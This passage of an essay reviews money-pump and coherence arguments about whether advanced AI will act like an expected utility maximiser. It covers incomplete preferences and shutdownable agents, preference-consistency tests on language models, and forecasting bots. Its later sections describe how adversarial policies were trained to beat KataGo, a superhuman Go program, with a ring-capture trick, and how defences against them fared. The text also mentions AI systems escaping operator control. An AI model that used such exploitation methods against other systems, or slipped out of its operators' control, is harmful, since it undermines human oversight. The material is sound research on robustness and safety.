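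Thornley argues that, in general, the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, reasons backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding B, as worse than A, when the agent prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A for a choice between two worse options.

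If this is right, it also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for their full versions all assume completeness. Thornley concludes that money pumps have not established any of the four. That seems slightly too strong, since Gustafsson's pumps against cycles and against reversed preferences between lotteries do not rely on completeness. An agent with gaps in its preferences therefore still has reason to avoid both.

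### Gustafsson's pump with precautions

Gustafsson agrees that Chang's pump fails, though for a different reason. He thinks that the woman should refuse the first trade, as a precaution against what she might do next. He then constructs a pump that uses this caution against her. She again starts with the egg, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
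2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

At the fourth offer she could choose either option, because she has a gap between the egg and the album less a dollar. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the album less a dollar and cannot get her anything she prefers to the album, so she would accept it as a precaution. The second offer is then in effect a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again she could choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with the egg less $2 and cannot get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she accepts it and pays a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free.

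Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. If she refuses to pay $1 to keep the egg, the policy forbids her to pay $2 for it later. If she then refuses the album, the policy forbids her to take it and pay $1. Knowing this, she can safely refuse the first offer, and she will end up with all her money and either the egg or the album.

Gustafsson considers a close relative of the policy, on which an agent follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. He accepts that his pump would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. By the fourth offer, the agent can no longer have the album for free and must choose between an egg and the album less a dollar. She does not prefer the egg, so he sees nothing irrational in her taking the album less a dollar. Rationality therefore does not guarantee that she will keep to her plan.

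Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on what advanced systems will actually do. This reply seems right for A1. An agent with incomplete preferences avoids the loss if it follows the policy, whether or not rationality requires it to. Bales still suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model an AI system's behaviour from outside, but he mentions this only in a footnote and does not defend it at length.

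### Do the gaps survive?

The policy must also avoid missing gains. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why not subagents* (2023), argued that an agent which never does worse than it could have done must be a utility maximiser. Thornley objected that they had considered only one rule for agents with gaps, a short-sighted one under which the agent refuses any trade it does not strictly prefer. Suppose the agent has the egg, and the trader will let it swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. An agent following the short-sighted rule refuses the first swap and misses the dollar.

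*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a better rule. The agent compares whole plans, sets aside any that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest, as long as it never switches to a plan that was worse than one it had earlier. Keeping the egg is worse than the plan that ends with the egg and an extra dollar, so the agent does not miss the dollar. Petersen proves that if an agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, an agent following this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

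Such an agent might still come to behave exactly as if its preferences were complete, a worry Petersen calls the trammelling concern. Each time the agent turns something down, the rule limits what it may choose later, and after enough choices the gaps in its preferences might make no practical difference. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. For agents that do not know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that trammelling does not occur if no new options turn up. If new options do turn up, the number of options the agent cannot compare with one another sets an upper limit on trammelling.

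A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* replied that the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan when it starts up and from then on acts as though its preferences were complete. This matters to Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that let people switch them off. If the agent picks its plan arbitrarily and then pursues it as single-mindedly as any maximiser, the gaps may not provide much safety. Petersen's theorems show that an agent can have gaps without taking sure losses, but not how useful those gaps would be.

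*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, a 2023 paper, concerns the principle that nobody should prefer one lottery to another unless they prefer at least one of its possible prizes to at least one of the other's. If an agent has gaps in their preferences across a wide enough range of options, this principle conflicts with independence, so the agent must give up one of the two. This is awkward for a theory of rational choice, but it is not in itself a sure loss.

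The sure-loss arguments in the table below all assume that the agent knows which offers are coming, reasons backwards from the last one, and decides only by its present preferences among the options still open.

| Axiom | Is there a sure-loss argument? | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Yes | Against cycles, an agent that will pay at least a little for what it prefers. Against other violations, also completeness and the assumption that a small cost breaks any tie. |
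| Independence | Yes | Against reversed preferences, an agent that will pay at least a little for what it prefers. For the full axiom, also completeness, transitivity and the principle that a better prize makes a better lottery. |
| Continuity | No, only a fixed payment to avoid an ever smaller risk | Even this weaker argument relies on the other three axioms. |
| Completeness | Disputed | Gaps that small costs do not close, an agent that takes precautions against its own arbitrary choices, and no policy like Thornley's. |

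## Whether advanced AI would be impossible to exploit

Premise A2 is that advanced AI will not be open to sure-loss exploitation. Dutch books and money pumps cannot establish this by themselves, because they show what an inconsistent agent may lose, but an agent could stay inconsistent and go on losing. The case for A2 has to rest on what developers would correct in AI systems and what the systems might correct in themselves.

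### Omohundro on self-improvement

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems which improve themselves converge on a single design, which he took from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. He explained why in a talk the following year. A system that can rewrite its own software has good reason to do so, because a faster algorithm will help it for as long as it runs. But a botched change will do equally lasting harm, especially if it alters the system's goals, so the system should first study its own workings and clarify its goals. It would then find its own inconsistencies and have a reason to remove them, since they waste resources by its own standards.

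Competitors also exploit inconsistency, but only after they find it. A shop may offer discounts that customers could combine to get an item for nothing, yet it loses no money until somebody tries. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for all its weaknesses before anyone exploited them, and to end up behaving like the rational agent of economic theory.

He added the condition that removing an irrationality must not take too many resources, and much of the later debate depends on it. Bales also doubts that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves in this way, so his version of the argument covers everything that makes AI more capable, including the work of human engineers.

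### Yudkowsky's more careful version

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that strong and general optimisation will remove any incoherence that people could predict and that would leave the agent noticeably worse off. He uses "optimisation" to mean any process that makes a system better at getting results, such as programming, training, natural selection or self-improvement.

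This can happen without anyone knowing decision theory. The taxi passenger might notice that she is $150 poorer and back where she started. If she were an AI system, its programmers might notice. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a score, going round in circles would score lower than staying put, so training would make circling rarer.

Yudkowsky does not expect an advanced AI to be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computing. Suppose someone asks a system how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 0.6. Later they ask how likely it is that the statement and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a proof the system had not thought of, so it answers 0.8. These answers are inconsistent, because the probability that two statements are both true can't be higher than the probability that one of them is. Anyone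 who recorded both answers could notice the inconsistency, but they would have struggled to predict where it would appear. Yudkowsky reasons that if an error is simple enough for people to predict, the system can also find it with little computation and remove it.

He lists several ways in which the claim could fail. A training process might make a system very capable without removing some particular kind of incoherence, and the system might not remove it either. An incoherence might be predictable but too harmless to be worth even a little computing time to fix. Someone might also build a system that is powerful without having undergone much optimisation, by running known algorithms on a huge amount of hardware while preventing the system from modifying itself or creating other agents. Elsewhere Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival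 would have undergone strong, general optimisation.

Other gaps are more speculative. The argument probably doesn't apply to a few of the possible designs for a mind. There may be a better way to make decisions than by probability and utility, and a system that used it might look incoherent to us without losing anything. Even if we can't find any incoherence in a system, it might be a mistake to reason about it as if it were coherent, though Yudkowsky knew of no case where this would matter. He advised against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

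### Bales's three premises

Bales sets out the argument with three premises, which he calls exploitability, avoidance and informativeness. Exploitability is the claim that a money pump supports each axiom of expected utility theory, so it corresponds to A1 for preferences. Avoidance is A2. Informativeness is the claim that we can make useful predictions about an AI system if we know it acts as an expected utility maximiser. Bales thinks all three are false as they stand, but that each has a weaker version worth keeping.

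Exploitability fails because there is no money pump for continuity, only a weaker argument about an agent that pays a fixed price to avoid an ever smaller risk. Bales doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid such payments. A system built to promote wellbeing might count the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed sum to reduce even a tiny chance of it. A fraudster could not easily profit from this. If he promised infinite value in return for £100, the system would have to consider that he might be lying, and that the £100 might have a better chance of doing infinite good elsewhere. Bales suggests that we could drop continuity, or keep it only as a simplifying assumption in our models of AI.

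The argument that advanced AI would avoid exploitation rests on the enormous effort that will go into making it capable. Engineers will fix mistakes, companies will abandon weaker systems for stronger ones, and AI systems will help to train their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this effort should make exploitable systems rarer. Bales accepts this but argues that removing the last inconsistencies would probably take more effort than it is worth.

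Company boards show that an organisation can remain inconsistent even under heavy competitive pressure. Suppose three directors have to choose between opening a factory, buying a rival and paying a dividend.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Dividend | Factory | Rival |
| Bob | Factory | Rival | Dividend |
| Carol | Rival | Dividend | Factory |

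The board prefers the factory to the rival, the rival to the dividend, and the dividend to the factory, each by two votes to one. Its preferences form a cycle like the taxi passenger's, even though each director's are transitive. Many boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles much or because voting's advantages make up for them. Bales adds that a democracy's preferences can also cycle as one government replaces another.

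He offers these cases as suggestive rather than decisive. A board can also protect itself easily by refusing to reopen a decision once it has voted. That keeps the company's money safe without making the board's preferences more consistent, and an AI system might protect itself in the same way.

### What coherence is worth

An agent may lose nothing from an inconsistency that nobody exploits. An exploiter has to know about the inconsistency, want to profit from it, and be able to offer the right trades. If an AI system had cyclic preferences over three rare minerals, for instance, only someone with access to those minerals could run the money pump.

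An agent can also lose without an exploiter, as Omohundro's bird did at the car bumper. But these losses arise in situations the agent actually meets, so a system could correct them as they came up. Preparing for every trade an imaginary adversary might propose is a much larger job.

Coherence also doesn't protect against strategic exploitation, so an adversary who can't money-pump an AI system might still threaten it or feed it false information. Bales leaves open the possibility that an adversary who obtained a system's source code might find its inconsistencies far more easily than people find each other's, which would make coherence more valuable to AI systems than to us.

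### What coherence costs

Developers could use the effort of making an AI system's preferences consistent for something else, such as teaching it more about financial markets. If the system is more likely to lose money to a well-informed trader than to a money pump, they might reasonably prioritize teaching it finance.

Coherence also takes computing power. A fully coherent system needs credences that fit together across every combination of facts it distinguishes. Thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, and each further fact doubles the number. Bales cites work arguing that expected utility maximisation becomes computationally intractable once an agent distinguishes enough possibilities. The difficulty remains even if the agent only acts as if it had calculated expected utilities, because its choices would still amount to a solution to the same problem.

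A system could avoid this problem by using shortcuts that usually come close to the best choice, or by grouping similar possibilities together, though it would then miss differences between them. The amount of computing needed is therefore a stronger objection to exact coherence than to rough coherence.

Finally, an agent with inconsistent preferences may have a reason not to fix them. Suppose an AI system with the taxi passenger's preferences is designing a successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to change at least one of them. If it reverses the preference for San Francisco over Berkeley, the successor will like Berkeley best and San Francisco least. When the successor is in San Francisco, it will pay $50 to go to Berkeley, which is worse by the original system's standards.

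This assumes that the original system cares about where its successor ends up in the same way as it cares about where it ends up itself. The cost is also limited, since the successor might pay once or twice and then stay in Berkeley, whereas the original could go on paying $150 a lap. So the original might still prefer a transitive successor if taxi drivers were already taking its money, but without such drivers the change would bring it only the cost.

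### How any behaviour can count as maximising utility

Even if a system satisfied all the axioms, we might learn very little from that. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case the trades could make sense even though they look like a money pump. Suppose that having the right food at each hour is worth 1 to it, the wrong food 0, and a penny 0.01. The three trades give it 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple would have given it only 1, so by these utilities it was right to trade.

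The same trick works for any behaviour, because we can assign a utility of 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point against the argument that coherence would make advanced AI dangerous. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches could be maximising the utility of twitching, and it would satisfy every axiom without threatening anyone.

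One might try to block the trick by defining outcomes as states of the world at a single moment, so that a banana counts as the same outcome whatever the time. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objects that this rules out sensible goals. For example, a writer may hope that somebody will read her book in every year of the next thousand, and whether she succeeds depends on the whole period rather than any single moment. But if preferences can be about whole histories, any sequence of actions counts as coherent again. Even the taxi passenger never returns to exactly the same state, since she comes home a little older and with new memories.

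Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and decision theory, proposed a compromise. We could treat two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process is likely to favour one over the other. For example, nobody who trains robots cares whether a robot twitches in one random pattern or another, so those patterns would count as one outcome. We could then no longer excuse the twitching robot by saying that it wanted that exact pattern.

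Dai's reading of Yudkowsky's claim is sensible, but the claim now has content only because of what the makers of AI systems care about. Shah and Ngo both reply that we might as well study those facts directly. Defenders of the argument point out that reinforcement learning scores a system on the results it achieves, so training should remove any preference for going in circles. That may well be true of systems trained this way, but it is a claim about training and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

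Bales similarly concludes that we can't predict anything from the fact that a system maximises expected utility unless we know roughly what its utilities are. We might get some idea of them from current training methods, or from a general tendency of successful agents to have simple goals. Once we know that much, he suggests, we may be able to predict more from what we know of the system's goals than from the formal theory.

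### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent in principle, but denies that this makes coherence arguments uninformative. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on those an observer could invent for it. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but we should expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

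Similarly, the twitching robot might have real preferences that its twitching does not serve. If it can notice this and stop twitching, it has a reason to stop. Its makers may also have a reason to change it, and less wasteful rivals may displace it. Grace concludes that coherence arguments describe a pressure that makes some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible.

She also expects this pressure to favour goal-directed behaviour. Suppose a system sometimes trades 15 blue balls for a red one and at other times trades a red ball for 10 blue ones. Each time it does both, it loses five blue balls. The easiest repair is to settle on an exchange rate in between, perhaps 12. The system is much less likely to develop a preference for one elaborate sequence of trades. After the repair, it pursues much the same goals with less waste, just as a company achieves more when it stops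 replacing its chief executive and reversing its plans.

Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make incoherent choices in the Allais puzzle. A system might also have nothing that counts as a preference, in which case the argument may not apply to it directly. Bales takes up Dai's point that optimisation acts on a system in its training environment, so we should expect coherence mainly in situations that resemble its training.

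### The opposite hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspects that the pressure is weaker than an opposite tendency. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which says that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). People are cleverer than other animals, he observes, but they pursue conflicting goals and constantly sabotage themselves.

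Bales mentions that a more intelligent agent might have less consistent preferences because it draws finer distinctions and has preferences about more things. Among 10 options, there are 120 sets of three over which preferences could form a cycle, and among 100 options there are 161,700. He also cites findings that many animals come closer than humans do to satisfying the axioms.

To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein asked acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But only 11 people took part, and they disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that a crow may look less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer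 of the reasons for its behaviour.

The question about coherence also combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how much the entity undermined itself, so people may have been judging different things. Even if the pattern is real, lower coherence would not necessarily make an agent less effective. If an agent's abilities grew tenfold while the share it applied coherently halved, it would still be five times as effective as before.

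### Tests on language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models by giving them the same problems many times. They split each model's error into bias, which is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is the part that changes. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

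error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

This share rose on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems tend to need more reasoning, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. Results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic errors on the hardest.

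Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, is weak evidence of whether the model can be exploited. A small model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03 would have an error-incoherence of 75%. A larger model with 0.001 and 0.009 would score 90%, even though it varies less and makes only a quarter of the error. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a broken model which always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the discussion below it, the Hot Mess researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and revised their blog post, but they stood by their finding that errors become more erratic on longer tasks.

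Tests of preferences bear more directly on A2. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between questions in pairs and then answer the ones they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Some models tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position, and without the worst of these the correlation was −0.60. On a separate set of workplace tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

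*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores from 0.957 for a small model to a perfect 1.000 for several large ones. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model it covered violated transitivity in ways that random noise around a single ranking could not explain.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test. They wrote seven versions of a statement, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same alternative. A model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time, less often than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini, which passed 74.3% of the time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time.

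These results do not support a general rule that more capable models have less consistent preferences, but they also give little reason to think that larger models are automatically more consistent. Time to reason seems to help, which fits the idea that a system can remove inconsistencies when it can notice them.

### A push towards coherence

Bales ends with a weaker form of avoidance that seems right. Heavy optimisation will probably make advanced AI more coherent than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it often meets, and above all where exploitation is a serious risk. Since AI systems will deal with people, the inconsistencies that optimisation reduces may include those that people can exploit.

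If the wholesaler's purchasing system quoted inconsistent prices to hundreds of suppliers a day, some of them would notice, the losses would show in the accounts, and the system's makers would have the evidence and the motive to correct it. But its preferences about whether the firm should merge with a competitor might stay inconsistent for years, because it would rarely face that choice and nobody could profit by offering it the same merger repeatedly.

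A2 should therefore be the claim that advanced AI will tend to be hard to exploit where exploitation is likely and damaging. A3 then becomes the claim that such a system will roughly resemble an expected utility maximiser in those situations. How close the resemblance will be is an open question, and A3 does not specify what the system would be trying to maximise.

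## Exploitability depends on the opponent

Even the weaker form of premise A2 does not specify who is trying to exploit the AI system. The same agent may be hard for one opponent to exploit and easy for another, as the bet on Fermat's Last Theorem showed. So we need to ask who could exploit an AI system, and with what resources.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Yudkowsky calls an agent efficient relative to an observer if it makes no error that the observer could predict in advance (Arbital, *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*). That observer cannot outdo the agent, but the agent can still be wrong. For example, a superintelligent AI might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But if we could tell beforehand that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could presumably tell too and lower it.

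Epistemic efficiency concerns an agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky compares it to the stock market, where the share prices of large companies are sometimes badly wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say which will rise or fall by 10% over the next month. Instrumental efficiency concerns an agent's actions, and means that its plan does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best plan the observer can think of. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to most of us, so if it makes an odd-looking pawn move, we should assume the move is better than it looks. The program may not be efficient relative to a grandmaster, who might find a better move if she had hours to study the position.

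Companies are not efficient even relative to ordinary investors. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that he was the wrong person for the job but had no way to profit from replacing him. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee success. A chess program that starts without its queen may lose to someone who could not improve on any of its moves.

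One comment on the article offers a short proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The proof assumes that it would correct any bias it knew about and would be better than people at every task, including predicting its own errors. It would therefore already have corrected any error that people could predict. But the assumption about predicting its own errors is very close to the conclusion. A system could be far better than people at almost everything and still be worse than they are at noticing one of its own biases.

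The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that few arguments about dangerous AI depend on efficiency. A system that is efficient relative to us is, roughly, smarter than us in every way, whereas most of the debate is about systems that are smarter in some ways. Christiano didn't expect the safety problem to change in kind when people lose their last advantage, though it would become harder for them to do anything useful. One respondent conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defended the idea mainly as an answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will follow some plan when they can think of a better one themselves.

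Christiano seems right about loss of control. Operators who can exploit an AI system in some respects may lose control of it anyway. For example, the wholesaler's purchasing system might predictably overpay for bananas every spring and still have sole access to the passwords.

### AI forecasters against the best people

Forecasting contests give a partial test of epistemic efficiency, since people who could predict an AI forecaster's errors should be able to beat it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

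The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring round, which Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in Wilson's summer ranking, but professionals held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

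Other evidence points to parity or better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records, though it last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they do on other kinds of question, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

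A tie in average accuracy doesn't show that either side's forecasts are efficient. If one weather forecaster predicts too much rain on the coast and another predicts too much in the hills, they might have identical scores, yet each could predict the other's errors. A more direct test would be to show the professionals the bots' forecasts and see whether they could improve on them. Still, the results make it much harder than it was in 2025 to believe that a skilled person could regularly win money from the best AI forecasters on questions like these.

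### Traders with limited computing power

In mathematics, an opponent's only advantage may be more computing power. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a standard of rationality that takes this into account. In the paper's setup, a program sets prices every day for bets on mathematical statements. Each bet pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate process gradually proves more statements, which settles the bets on them.

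A trader in this model is a rule for choosing which bets to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. We value the trader's holdings under every way the unsettled statements could still turn out. The trader exploits the program if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the program forever prices one statement at 40 cents and its denial at 50 cents. A trader could buy both bets every day and gain 10 cents each time without risk.

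The paper calls a program that meets the standard a logical inductor. No trader running in polynomial time can exploit it. A trader runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². The guarantee doesn't cover a trader that needs 2ⁿ steps, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. By day 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

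Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one, though it is far too slow to use in practice. Roughly, their program simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and finds prices at which the traders' combined orders would make almost nothing, whichever statements turned out to be true.

A logical inductor can still be open to a Dutch book on any given day. It guarantees only that no polynomial-time trader can keep profiting for ever at bounded risk, and it sets no advance limit on how much such a trader might make before its profits stop. The guarantee is in that respect weaker than full coherence, but a computer can achieve it.

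A trader with more computing power may do better. Suppose that on day n the program must price the statement that the 2ⁿth digit of π is even. With known methods, the number of steps needed to find that digit grows at least about as fast as 2ⁿ. If polynomial-time traders can find no pattern in these digits, the price will settle near 50 cents. A trader with time to calculate the digit can buy the bet when the digit is even and sell it when it is odd, gaining about 50 cents each time. If she waits for each bet to be settled before making the next, she never has much more than 50 cents at stake, and her total profit grows without limit.

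Another way to limit a bookmaker is to cap the number of bets he can combine in a Dutch book. Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) considers bookmakers who can combine bets on at most k logically related statements, and measures their arbitrage profit. Suppose exactly one of ten horses will win a race, and a bettor gives each horse a credence of 0.11. A bookmaker who can combine ten bets can sell her one on each horse, each paying $1 if that horse wins. He collects $1.10 and pays out only $1. A bookmaker limited to nine collects at most 99 cents and might have to pay out $1, so he cannot guarantee a profit.

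As k rises, the guaranteed profit never falls. For a fixed k, a computer can check for these Dutch books in polynomial time. But checking a whole set of credences for coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of statements grows. Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can only be coherent up to some level. This seems right as a general rule, although some large sets of statements are easy to check. For the ten horses, adding up the credences is enough.

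### Exploitability in games

Game theorists measure a strategy's exploitability against the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the value of the game is what each side can expect to get if both play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than this an opponent can expect to get by playing the best response to it.

Take rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The game is symmetrical, so its value is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent's expected gain per round depends on what he plays against her:

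| Opponent always plays | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.25 (beats scissors) − 0.25 (loses to paper) | 0 |
| Paper | 0.5 (beats rock) − 0.25 (loses to scissors) | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.25 (beats paper) − 0.5 (loses to rock) | −0.25 |

Paper is the best response, so her exploitability is 0.25, and she can expect to lose about 25 points over 100 rounds to someone who always plays paper. But she could expect to break even against someone who always played rock and to win against someone who always played scissors. If she played each option a third of the time, she could expect to break even against any opponent.

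This is strategic exploitation, since the opponent who plays paper still loses a quarter of the rounds. It also shows that a player can win often and still be easy to exploit. If her usual opponents all favoured scissors, she would have an excellent record until she met someone who preferred paper.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides the best evidence on whether very strong play protects an AI system from exploitation. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, which should teach them to fix any weakness an opponent could use. An idealised version of this training ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit.

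Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, through many games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from them. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position and use the output to plan ahead, but it had no access to the network's internal workings.

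The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (that is, without looking ahead). It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the attack and obtained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the ring is captured.

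The second adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of the games in a 50-game match when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour even on expensive home computers. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

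Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat any normal opponent.

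An ordinary match shows roughly how large that head start is. The Chinese outlet 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Few people in the Go world had expected him to win, even with the two-stone head start he had in the deciding game.

Before 2022, an amateur had good reason to think KataGo efficient relative to her, as most of us think chess programs are. But in these ring positions she could see the danger before KataGo detected it and predict its mistake. KataGo had been popular since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had used the trick against it. An agent's errors may be very hard to find even if they are easy to understand once someone points them out.

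### Defences

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against an improved network that examined just 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to stop it. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the usual design. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defended programs at some settings.

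| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on attack positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

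Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look minor to a person and are no harder for a person to defend against, but a network that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. In a new kind of attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbade it to recapture. This attack won 91% of games against a network from December 2023 searching 512 positions per move.

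The defences did make attacks less reliable and increase the computing power they required. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any fixed attack took little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. The researchers suggest looking for faster ways to find attacks, training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still probing it.

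Nobody seems to have published tests of these attacks on KataGo networks newer than May 2024. KataGo's developers are now training transformer models, but the vision transformer's results give little reason to expect that changing the network will stop them. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can still beat the top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. The remark was casual, and the article does not specify which version of any program he meant.

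The effect may not be specific to Go, since a similar result has been found in a digital card game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) reports that agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each agent had only one such test.

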